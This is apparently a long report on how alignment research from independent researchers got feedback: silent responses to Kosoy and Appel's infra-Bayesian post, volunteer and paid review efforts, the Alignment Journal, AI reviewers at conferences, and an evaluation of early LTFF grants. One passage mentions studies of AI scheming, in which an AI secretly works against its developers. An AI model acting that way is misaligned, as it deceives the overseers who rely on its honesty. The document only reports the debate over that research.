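The team had considered Hase's record and decided that he did not yet meet the bar. The same team member conceded that they might have a blind spot about interpretability, because its researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues and the moderators had missed much of their work.

The comparison with curators is a good reason to admit few members, but it does not excuse leaving three applications unanswered. Hase found the comparison helpful and said the website should state it. He also asked for a way to request promotion and get a reason for a refusal, even if it was only one sentence. The team member had thought explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff, but the August guide gave Hase most of what he had asked for. It announced a queue in which non-members could submit work directly to the forum. The team promised a decision within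 three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for any refusal. In the meantime, the post would appear on LessWrong.

Hase also had other places to publish. He thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his review onto the forum. An independent researcher without academic experience would have found it much harder to get into a conference, and funders read the forum when they judged applicants. But many independent researchers already spent their time on LessWrong and would not have minded starting there.

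### A mathematical post without comments

Vanessa Kosoy had no difficulty getting access to the forum, and by late 2020 she had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments there. She worked independently in Israel and described herself in her profile as supported by MIRI and the LTFF. MIRI funded her as a research associate but did not employ her.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report lists a grant of $100,000 for her work on a mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, could not fully understand her agenda. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few other independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, and he was more excited about this grant than any other in the round.

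On 30 November 2021 Kosoy and her co-author, Alexander Appel, posted *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of what they call naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. In the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, the agent sits outside its environment, receives observations and sends back actions, but a real AI is a computer inside the world. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so the agent also needs what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which connect a description of the physical universe to, for example, the pixels of its camera.

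They argue that an agent that reasons this way will make strange mistakes. Suppose it wonders what would happen if someone threw a towel over its camera. From its point of view, all the pixels going black is a very simple event, so a hypothesis that the world behaves differently afterwards is only slightly more complicated than one in which nothing special happens. The agent may therefore take seriously the idea that the towel will break the laws of physics. It also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count a theory's success in explaining that existence as evidence for the theory.

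In their alternative, each hypothesis covers the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs together. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. The agent can then locate itself in the world by determining which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on.

"Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, to cover uncertainty it cannot put a number on. Kosoy later told a reader that the theory does not work without this. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

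Kosoy and Appel thus claimed to have a formal decision theory for an agent that is part of its world, but not a working AI or a complete solution to alignment. The post deals mainly with finite cases, and they had not yet proved that such an agent would learn faster than the standard kind.

Five weeks later nobody had commented. Kosoy mentioned on a weekly call for alignment researchers that she would like some feedback, and another participant, Evan R. Murphy, thought she seemed a little disappointed. Murphy, a former Google software engineer, was also an independent alignment researcher.

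Readers did eventually respond, and the post now has 23 comments. One reader asked for an explanation of the "monotonicity principle" without symbols. Kosoy answered that, roughly, the agent must always prefer the universe to run more computations. It follows that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another separate world can never make things worse. The reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could describe human beings. Kosoy said she did not know, but suggested several possibilities.

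About a year after the post appeared, she called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel had already written, before the comments, that the theory seemed to put odd constraints on what an agent can want, but the exchange put the objection into words that people could judge without following the mathematics.

The proofs are in two companion posts. Kosoy's list of posts shows no comments on either, though someone may have checked the proofs privately. Wentworth and Lorell had better luck with readers of their resampling theorem.

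### Murphy's search for other neglected posts

After the call, Murphy looked for other posts that readers might have forgotten. Murphy (2022), in *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, went through about 200 posts and listed those that met four conditions:

- The post had at least 20 points, a cut-off that Murphy admitted was arbitrary.
- It had no comments on the Alignment Forum and no links from other posts there. Comments on LessWrong did not disqualify it, and neither did comments or links by its own authors.
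- It was more than two weeks old.
- It was original research, which ruled out event announcements and posts that only linked to something elsewhere.

The list shows that readers could approve of a piece of research without anyone on the forum discussing it, but not how common this was. Murphy had looked at roughly a tenth of the about 2,000 posts then on the forum, and offered the results only as examples. Some of the listed posts may have been so clear and self-contained that nobody had anything to add. Others may have had a good discussion on LessWrong or in private.

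The 20-point cut-off also removed every post that few people had voted for. That made sense for finding promising work, but it left out beginners whose posts had attracted neither votes nor comments. Murphy later acknowledged that the number of comments is also a weak measure of whether an author got useful feedback. A post with one poor comment would have failed the test, though its author might have been no better off than Kosoy.

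Murphy thought it was worth reminding people of such posts from time to time if there was even a 10 per cent chance that a lack of response was holding up someone's research. Authors might be too shy to do it themselves. Murphy wanted at least one person to read each promising post and give a first impression, a more modest aim than the in-depth peer review that another group had been trying to organise.

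Readers suggested other remedies. Jon Garcia proposed letting authors or readers mark a post as needing feedback, which would return it to the front page at intervals until enough people had commented. Murphy added that the site could limit each author to two or three marked posts at a time, or give double karma for comments on them, with the author donating the extra points.

Another researcher asked whether a poor comment was better than none. They understood why people wanted high standards, but said any response was very motivating and silence was discouraging. Murphy thought people should usually comment, because a remark that seemed obvious to the reader might be what the author needed.

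The site does not seem to have adopted the marking system or the extra karma. The thread did prompt one reader to comment on a post about how DeepMind had trained its game-playing agents.

### Why readers stayed silent

Kosoy's case is informative because several common explanations for silence do not apply to it. She was well known on the forum, respected researchers had recommended her, and the post eventually reached 114 points. Her subject was not unpopular either. When 34 early users were surveyed in 2018 about what they wanted to read, they gave new theoretical work of the kind done at MIRI the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5.

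Notation was the most obvious obstacle. The site estimates a reading time of 42 minutes for the main post and another 46 for the two sets of proofs, but new mathematics takes far longer to read than ordinary prose. One reader had wanted to study the post but put it off because of the dense notation, and then forgot. This reader also had a new baby and a paper to revise, and said that a short comment from anyone who had understood the post would have helped. Another understood each definition when it first appeared but could not keep them all in mind.

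This is a problem for authors like Kosoy. The first reader to work through a theory has the hardest job, and can make the theory easier for others to follow by writing a summary or asking a simple question. If nobody does so while the post is on the front page, later readers are less likely to find the post.

Anyone who wanted to assess this post also had to learn infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy and Appel had developed in earlier posts. One reader interested in naturalized induction said that the mathematics competed for time with many other things they needed to learn. Even someone who learned it might have no use for it in their own work. Experienced researchers mostly had their own agendas, each with its own terms and assumptions, and nobody paid them to read other people's.

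Work in an unfashionable style had the same trouble, even when it involved no difficult mathematics. The 50-year-old researcher who commented on Wentworth's guide said it was about equally valid to see the forum as a big tent that welcomed every new idea or as a social site for researchers who preferred certain problems and ways of working on them. The moderators' remark about interpretability supports the second description, at least for the period before 2021.

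Authors could make their notation easier to follow. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page for brief notes, Kosoy has argued that informative writing should be easy to skim, because readers' time is valuable and they need to decide whether a text deserves closer attention. In March 2022, less than three months after Murphy's list, she advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism. The advertisement scored 129 points, more than the theory itself.

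In April 2022 Kosoy also sought a researcher to work on her theory with her through ALTER, a new Israeli charity, with money from the FTX Future Fund. Unlike a forum reader, a paid collaborator has a reason to spend months learning a framework, but few independent researchers could raise the money to hire one.

### The forum in 2025 and 2026

The written rules have hardly changed. In September 2025, the forum's help page, which includes the section *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still had its August 2021 text. The team may have changed its practice without rewriting the page, so submissions may no longer get an answer within three days.

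The reading list on that page had long been out of date by then. One newcomer who followed it in order in late 2021 started with *Embedded Agency* and found it a confusing introduction. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. A team member agreed that it needed updating and offered to use any paragraph readers sent.

As the field grew, the site team became less sure what the forum was for. One member wrote that the team had never intended it as the central place for all alignment discussion. They had founded it when nearly everyone in the field had read the same background material on LessWrong, which was no longer true. The member also wished there were another forum for alignment researchers and thought the team might rename this one or shut it down, but it stayed open.

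Kosoy's use of the site has changed. She now leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER and is doing the same research for a PhD at the Technion, a university in Israel. In April and June 2025 she announced two technical papers in short LessWrong posts that linked to the papers elsewhere. The first post drew four comments and the second drew two. A doctoral student's supervisor is expected to read her work, so comments presumably matter less to Kosoy than they did in 2021. In January 2026 she was taking applications from people who wanted her as a mentor.

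A new journal may take over part of the forum's role. The founders of *An Alignment Journal* plan to begin with conceptual and theoretical research, the kind that independent researchers mostly posted on the forum. They want to use language models to flag checkable errors, find suitable reviewers and check the reviewers' comments against the paper. This could reduce the work of reviewing a post like Kosoy and Appel's, though the journal would still need people willing to learn the theory.

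## Attempts to create peer review for forum research

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret carried out the in-depth peer review that Murphy mentioned. In February 2021, Shimi asked readers which Alignment Forum posts the group should examine (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi 2021). Shimi had noticed that people, Shimi included, mostly commented on posts close to their own research or used the comments to write down their own ideas. A good academic reviewer, by contrast, can improve a piece of work dramatically.

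Nobody knew what a good review of a forum post would look like. The group planned to write some, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and turn the answers into guidelines that the forum might adopt. Members of the LessWrong team supported the idea, but the project had no official status.

Shimi and Collman were both LTFF grantees, so reviewing other people's posts took time away from the research the fund would look at if they reapplied.

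### How the reviewers chose posts

The reviewers already had some posts in mind but knew that these leaned towards subjects they were comfortable with. They would consider almost any research on the forum and asked people to give a reason with each suggestion. Authors could suggest their own work.

John Wentworth offered five posts for review. He thought the forum was right to tolerate half-finished ideas by default, but wanted authors who were confident in a post to be able to say "come at me bro", so that readers would try hard to refute it. A post that survived would then deserve more trust. Another researcher had written about why quantum computing would not help with alignment, and wanted to know why readers kept asking how it would.

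Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about when advanced AI might arrive, suggested starting with the posts with the most karma, since errors in popular posts do more damage. He also proposed two of his own posts, a logical argument against a well-known paper and a looser piece about computing power. When Shimi asked which mattered more, Kokotajlo picked the computing piece because more decisions depended on it, although he suspected it suited the reviewers less. It became the subject of the first review.

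### A trillion times more computing power

In the post, Kokotajlo imagined that people had a trillion times as much computing power as in 2020, or 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs). He sketched some projects they could attempt, such as rerunning evolution in simulation, and asked readers how likely it was that one of them would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

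The question came from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much extra computing power developers would need to build transformative AI with only the knowledge they had in 2020, and then allowed for cheaper computing and better methods. She gave a 50 per cent chance that 12 OOMs or fewer would be enough, but Kokotajlo thought readers should choose a higher figure. By his calculation, someone who chose 80 per cent and otherwise kept the shape of Cotra's estimate should put the median date for transformative AI in the late 2030s.

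*Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* summarised the post, looked for its underlying hypotheses and assessed its relevance to the field. It concluded that the post's relevance depended mostly on the world getting 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute within a short time, and it raised practical doubts about memory and bandwidth. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he did not assume this would happen, or even believe it. Raising the probability from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies every part of the estimate below 12 OOMs by 1.6, including the first six OOMs, some of which developers might reach soon.

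Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie *by* a certain amount of computing power, and one reviewer admitted to misreading this as *at* that amount. But the reviewer still saw a gap in the argument, because learning that something can be built for 10¹² dollars is no reason to think it can be built for 10⁶.

Kokotajlo answered with a different comparison, in which someone with no idea how much steel a local bridge will need learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. That person can rule out larger amounts, but should spread the probability they had given those amounts over everything that remains, including the small amounts, rather than pile it all just below the limit.

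Another participant showed that this rule can fail, using two fair coins:

- If the first coin lands heads, you score 1.
- If the first lands tails and the second heads, you score 2.
- If both land tails, you score 3.

The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. You now learn that the second coin landed heads, so a score of 3 is impossible. Scores of 1 and 2 now have a 50 per cent chance each, because the second coin has no bearing on whether the first landed heads. Spreading the 25 per cent for a score of 3 in proportion would wrongly give 67 per cent for a score of 1 and 33 per cent for a score of 2.

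Kokotajlo worked out how this might apply to AI. The first coin represents whether researchers soon have important new ideas, in which case fewer than 7 OOMs will be enough. The second represents whether current methods keep improving with scale, in which case 7 to 12 will be enough. A reader whom the post convinces about scaling should then move all the freed probability to the 7 to 12 range and leave the chance that fewer than 7 will be enough unchanged.

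He agreed that this made a fair amount of sense, but did not think the benefits of scaling were confined to that range. He could have written a similar post about nine OOMs, or six, that would have been only somewhat less plausible. He also thought it overconfident to put 60 per cent on the range from 7 to 12 and almost nothing just above it. The other participant eventually agreed that the probability of six or fewer should rise, though less than proportionally.

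The review's main criticism misread Kokotajlo's post, and asking him about it before publication would probably have prevented the mistake. In LessWrong's later annual review, one user agreed that the reviewers had not described the post fairly. Still, the reviewers usefully drew attention to its weakest step. In the argument that followed, Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had not explained how the probability below 12 OOMs should be distributed, which his conclusion about timing depended on.

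### The second review and the end of the project

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback even though no feedback can be fully trusted, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. His main example was language, which people learn to use well without a perfect standard to copy.

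Perret objected that language has no single correct use. Journalists and novelists follow different and often conflicting norms, so a system that became better than humans at many kinds of writing would not be approaching one ideal. He also thought that Demski had not shown in the post why the agenda's requirements were critical for safety, though Demski had argued for this in a later one. To Perret, a technical section at the end seemed to be for a different audience and would have been better as a separate post. He commented on how clear the section was but did not check whether its argument was correct.

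A reader questioned whether the group should publish such reviews without the author's permission. Academic review is usually private, and people might stop posting rough ideas if they feared a prominent bad review that their friends would read. The reviewers thought anyone who published on an open forum would value a thoughtful response, but agreed to make a habit of telling authors in advance.

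Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that the series aimed to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. It produced at least two full reviews but no official process. Shimi, who later ran an incubator for new researchers, attributed the project's end to lack of time. This is plausible, since each review required understanding somebody else's framework, getting two colleagues to approve the text and then defending it in a long discussion, all without pay.

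### Using LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong already had an annual review in which users nominate old posts, review them and vote on which have lasting value. *Review AI Alignment posts*, written by a member of the site team in the winter of 2022–23, proposed using this process for alignment research from 2021. The team member had hesitated to set up anything more official because the field was preparadigmatic. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts, and the most popular ones needed careful review because people might base new research on them for years.

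The proposal listed Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, among those who had wished for more review. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused or made claims without supporting them. But he thought reviewers could correct this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to. He also predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, when he wanted reviews to focus on the details.

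One commenter suggested a form with separate sections for the importance of the work and for its details. Shah doubted that this would change much. He said that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on the details, but that forum commenters were not very good at them and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper.

Another commenter thought Shah was asking too much of reviewers, who only need to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. If an author and a reviewer each miss 30 per cent of the errors in a draft, about 9 per cent get past both when their oversights are unrelated, but 30 per cent do when they miss the same errors. Shah accepted the point and called his original comment overstated, but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

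The commenter was right about what a reviewer needs, as the history of Wentworth and Lorell's faulty theorem shows. Gillen and Harwood only had to read the proof closely, not know more about natural latents than the people who invented them. Shah doubted that anyone would read so closely, and the evidence from the forum mostly supports him. Kosoy and Appel's post received no comments for weeks, and even Perret, who had set out to imitate peer review, did not review the technical part of Demski's agenda.

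A supporter of the annual review found Shah's position self-defeating, since Shah and the other critics presumably reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them and could write good reviews themselves. Shah answered that he already wrote reviews. He had posted several detailed comments in the previous six months and gave authors private feedback on papers. Making that feedback public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. He doubted that his reviews had much value to anyone except the authors.

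The supporter also thought readers would find it useful to know that a highly rated post was controversial. Shah said everyone knew this already, because researchers disagreed about the value of almost everything outside their own cluster. He saw some use in marking which *technical* claims people disputed. He guessed that he had spent about six months in total debating the larger disagreements, and thought the hard part was finding a way to make progress on them.

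An annual review also catches errors late. By the winter of 2022–23, other people might already have built on a mistake in a 2021 post. The same supporter suggested that detailed reviews are probably most useful soon after publication, while importance is easier to judge two years later.

### Why authors stayed away from journals

Academic journals and conferences already had reviewers, but few independent researchers submitted work to them. A commenter in the annual-review discussion, who was considering starting a journal, gave several reasons. Existing venues were so slow that four months counted as a good turnaround. They had few reviewers who knew alignment, so authors got complaints about side issues, often from reviewers who had made little effort. Many alignment researchers had also never learned to write the kind of paper machine learning conferences accept, and a bad experience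 or two had put them off.

Independent researchers had particular trouble getting reviewed because a shortage of mentors made it harder to learn to write academic papers. One in the discussion wanted to publish academically but had no collaborator or teacher to show them how, and found the gap too large to cross. The commenter who had a plan for a journal agreed that learning to write such papers takes a long time, and said it is one of the main things PhD students do in their first year or two. They thought much of this practice was useful and not just jumping through hoops.

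Some people doubted that academic review would have helped. Larks, who surveyed the field's output every year for donors, complained of many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" and thought conventional peer review was extremely bad at dealing with them. Alex Flint quoted this in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* and added that it was very hard to say, even years later, which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward. If so, reviewers may be able to identify a wrong proof but not judge whether the problem was worth working on.

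Others held that nothing needed fixing because researchers already sent drafts to their peers. The commenter who wanted a journal doubted this, arguing that authors would probably ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. Those people would also offer too little, because criticism takes effort to give.

### The charge of insularity

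Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar criticism of the whole field. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the article, AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building their own system of training, funding and publication, and lost outside scrutiny in the process. Funders and researchers often live, work and socialise in the same few places, where they may mistake groupthink for truth.

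The article's examples come mostly from organisations. Academics who work on language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. A group of researchers has compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who wanted apes to talk read too much into what they saw. The critics do not dismiss the danger, but they want people who take it seriously to be more careful about their evidence.

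The article also reports that David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and did not want to.

The first of these answers is largely a concession. The slowness of peer review is also a weak excuse, because machine learning researchers routinely post papers online before submitting them to a conference. Transformer also admits that peer review in computer science can be exceptionally bad, with unpaid and overworked academics handing the job to ChatGPT. An author could reasonably expect little from such a review, but submitting the paper would still have reached readers who did not already share the forum's assumptions.

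The charge applies only partly to independent researchers. Möhn in Kagoshima and Byrnes in Boston were hardly part of a Bay Area social circle, and Möhn would have liked to work with everyone he wanted to talk to. Peter Hase, who had academic training, found it easier to publish at a conference than on the forum. Most independent researchers seem to have stayed away from conferences more because they did not know how to get in than because they wanted to avoid scrutiny. But the effect on quality was much the same, since the people who read their posts, gave them references and decided on their grants largely belonged to one community.

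### Paid reviewers

The most serious attempt to close this gap began at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical and conceptual alignment research first held in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers thought both sides' complaints had substantial truth to them. Academics found alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while alignment researchers found academics slow, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems.

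*Proceedings of ILIAD: Lessons and Progress* (2025) describes the review and publication of nine papers from the conference. The organizers of the review were satisfied with the quality, but the process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others and assigned these at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise.

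For the 2025 conference, the organisers paid reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The total came to about $850 a paper. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

The Alignment Journal grew out of these experiments. In April 2026 it proposed paying reviewers more, with a base of $100 plus $20 a page that would double for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, along with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders thought about $3,000 a paper was reasonable when the research itself typically costs $50,000 to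 $200,000. They also want to prevent long reviews based on misunderstandings, a problem for Kokotajlo's reviewers, by letting reviewers ask an author questions before writing a full report.

Payment addresses the problem that ended Shimi's project, but editors might favour their friends, and some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money.

By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy and professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London. Paul Christiano was an adviser. The editors judge whether a paper is correct, insightful and valuable to at least some alignment researchers. They welcome counterexamples and refutations, which authors seldom get credit for elsewhere, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They reject agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. When a reader of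 *An Alignment Journal coming soon* asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the founders worried that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. Much of what independent researchers posted between 2018 and 2022 would therefore still have depended on forum comments for review.

In September the journal was taking papers only by invitation, but it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its board includes academics, which partly addresses the criticism of insularity. However, some of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pays Wentworth and Lorell.

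### AI reviewers

Conferences have meanwhile tested AI systems as reviewers on a much larger scale. The Alignment Journal's survey of such experiments describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers under full review received one clearly labelled AI review without a score. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each and took under 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures of quality, and finding technical errors was among their largest leads. The AI reviews were weaker on novelty and significance, and they tended to nitpick. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

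At ICLR 2025, another large conference, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected human reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague comment specific. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, human judges preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time.

Shah expected human reviewers on the forum to repeat arguments about significance and miss the details, but the AI reviewers at AAAI were strongest on details. They could have gone through the proofs behind Kosoy and Appel's post without needing a free month or an interest in the subject. Most AAAI papers used established methods, so an AI might do worse with a new conceptual framework, but the pilot used 2025 models, and current ones are considerably better.

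Besides its own automated checks, the Alignment Journal may buy a specialised AI report for about $30 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that it would not influence their first impressions. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, has compared human and AI ratings on a few dozen papers. The best models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, though the sample was too small for a precise comparison. The Unjournal's staff considered in *Team Discussion* (2026) whether to take on more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work.

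For an independent researcher without contacts, a cheap AI report is a real improvement over no feedback. It can find a flawed proof before publication and requires no introduction. It helps less with a grant application, because the LTFF's managers relied on references from researchers they trusted.

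## What an outside evaluation of early grants found

Nuño Sempere, a researcher interested in evaluating effective altruism projects, seems to have made the first public attempt to find out how the LTFF's grants had turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. When he published it in June 2021, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

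Ozzie Gooen suggested the project because LTFF grants had met a fairly high standard and were easy to list. The evaluation came from outside the fund but was still connected to it, because Gooen had received money in both rounds.

### How Sempere judged the grants

Sempere based his conclusions on a brief search for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He consulted few other people, partly to keep costs down and partly to learn how far public information would go. He had the fund's write-ups but not the applications. When a reader asked what "expected" meant in his categories, he said he had judged whether each grantee achieved the purpose given in the write-up, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan.

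| Outcome | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| All evaluated grants | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He did not want to use personal information that people had given him when nobody was thinking about an evaluation. These five bring the total to 28, the number of grants the managers recommended in the two rounds, so he seems to have included the two that private donors paid for.

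Sempere wrote a verdict on every grant he evaluated but published only two. He thought many grantees would find a public verdict unfair or stressful, and that others might treat grantees badly if their verdict was poor. His judgements were speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee a lot of harm. Most of the grantees who failed had probably taken a reasonable risk. He showed the full document to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

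One published verdict concerns Robert Miles's $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he had made since averaged 107,000. If the fund gave a similar sum each year, it paid less than 10 cents a view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he could not tell whether the viewers went on to become researchers or donors.

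The other is about Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow that received $50,000. Sempere wrote to its organiser, who said that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020 and that the centre had since supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Most of his information came from the organiser's reply, which suggests that he may have missed a lot about people he didn't contact.

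Keeping the other verdicts private was considerate, but outsiders cannot check them. One reader pointed out that a success rate is not very informative if readers cannot see what the evaluator counted as a failure, and asked for comparisons with other funders. Gooen, who had read the private version, found few surprises in it and thought regular forum readers could reach roughly similar verdicts from the list of grantees.

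### From 39 to 74 per cent

Eleven grants met or exceeded expectations. The success rate depends on what one does with the grants Sempere could not or would not judge:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluated grants | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| The same, by money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| Without the six that had little information | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| With those six as successes | 17 of 23 | 74% |
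| With the five unevaluated grants added to the total | 11 of 28 | 39% |

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", but did not show how he got it, and it is lower than the 48 per cent in his own table. Only the last row falls within his range, and it counts five grants he never examined as failures. The share of the money comes close at 41 per cent, or 33 per cent if the total includes the unevaluated $195,000.

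The success rate is lower when measured by money, mainly because the grants with little information were larger, averaging $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the successes. A few large grants can change this rate a lot. The largest grant in the two rounds, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, made up about 15 per cent of all the money the managers recommended.

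The 65 per cent figure assumes that the six grants with little public information did about as well as the others. That assumption is generous if people with good results tend to publish them. The 74 per cent figure is the upper limit for the 23 grants, reached only if all six succeeded.

### Few of the grants paid for alignment research

The sample contained very little of the work that independent alignment researchers do. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants, none to an individual for alignment research. The grants went to a summer school on AI safety, an online forecasting community, a one-day meeting for AI researchers, and two organisations, MIRI and Ought.

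Four of the 23 recommendations in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report clearly fit the description: grants of $30,000 each to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan, David Girardo and Alex Turner. Turner was a PhD student at the time, so three of the four were working independently. The four make up 14 per cent of the 28 grants and about 12 per cent of the money.

Three other grants came close. One paid for retraining in machine learning before a PhD, one for independent research into AI forecasting and strategy, and one for general research with another researcher. Including these, the total is seven grants and $180,000. The rest of the money went to things like a forecasting website, a biosecurity meeting, a psychology postdoc, a careers workshop and copies of a novel.

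The overall rate of 11 successes in 23 grants therefore hardly constrains the rate for alignment research. Even if Sempere evaluated all four of the clear cases, they could all have succeeded, along with 7 of the other 19 grants (37 per cent), or all have failed, while 11 of the other 19 succeeded (58 per cent). Some of the four may also have been among the five grants he left out.

His answer to a reader's question is more informative than the table. He said that, judging by public evidence, individuals doing research had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. But some people with vague plans had also done well, and he suspected he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. He also said that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations, and that people who planned conferences and workshops had generally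 held them.

This is only mildly encouraging for independent research, because he was describing a handful of people, some of whom researched subjects other than alignment. The sample also predates the LTFF's first grants to John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy.

### Why counting successes is not enough

The managers practised hits-based giving, so they expected many grants to fail and hoped that a few would do enough good to make up for the failures.

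A hypothetical fund makes 28 grants of $30,000. Each has a 2 per cent chance of producing research worth $3 million to the donors, and otherwise produces nothing. The average return is 0.02 × $3 million, or $60,000 a grant, which is twice the cost. A more cautious fund also makes $30,000 grants, which succeed 90 per cent of the time but are worth only $25,000 when they do. Its average return is $22,500 a grant, so it loses a quarter of its money. A count of successes would still rank the cautious fund far above the other.

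The first fund's results would also be very erratic. The chance that all 28 of its grants fail is 0.98²⁸, or about 57 per cent, so a good policy would probably look like a total waste. Over 820 grants it could expect about 16 successes, and the chance of getting none would be negligible. Even an evaluator who could value every grant exactly would need far more than two rounds to judge a fund like this.

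Sempere could not estimate how much value the grants produced. His table would count a grant that slightly exceeded a modest aim the same as one that produced something extraordinary. As a reader pointed out, the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99 per cent of the total value, and that grant might have fallen short of its own goals.

Readers also disagreed about whether more failures would have been good or bad. Sempere found 30 to 40 per cent intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk.

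Sempere replied that this makes sense if a fund has to choose among duds, sure things and a few "golden tickets", and the sure things are worth much less than the average gamble. He doubted that projects divide so neatly. If their value varies continuously, with many small successes and a few very large ones, seeing some succeed should usually raise one's opinion of the whole set. The reader still worried that managers who prefer typical, safe-looking proposals might systematically miss the outliers. A high success rate can result from that, but also from choosing well.

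Oliver Habryka had raised a related problem in the April 2019 report, when explaining the $50,000 grant to MIRI. He expected projects to differ greatly in value, which is an argument for giving much more to the best ones. But this helps only if the funder can identify them in advance, and he had trouble saying how uncertain he was about that. So hits-based giving explains why a good fund may have many failures, but it is no reason to believe that a particular fund will find the hits.

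Among the 17 grants with enough information, six did better than expected, five about as expected, and six worse. Sempere inferred these expectations from the write-ups two years later, so they were not the managers' own forecasts. Another reader took the results as a sign of good calibration, but the managers had not published any probabilities to test.

### Track records and missing evidence

Sempere found that grantees seemed to have done significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. Gooen drew the same conclusion from the private document, and distinguished people who had produced something valuable before from those who merely seemed prestigious. Sempere thought this pointed to a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show they can do it, and get paid later. He added that the model has tradeoffs but did not say what they were.

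A fund that waits for applicants to have a track record will make fewer mistakes, but it will also miss capable people who, unlike Wentworth or Steven Byrnes, cannot afford to build one without pay.

The finding also concerns how well the grantees did, not how much the grants helped. Suppose an experienced person has a 70 per cent chance of success with a grant and 50 per cent without, while a newcomer has 30 per cent with one and 5 per cent without. With grants, the experienced person succeeds more than twice as often, but the grant adds 20 percentage points to that person's chance of success and 25 to the newcomer's. Sempere's searches could not show what grantees would have done without the money.

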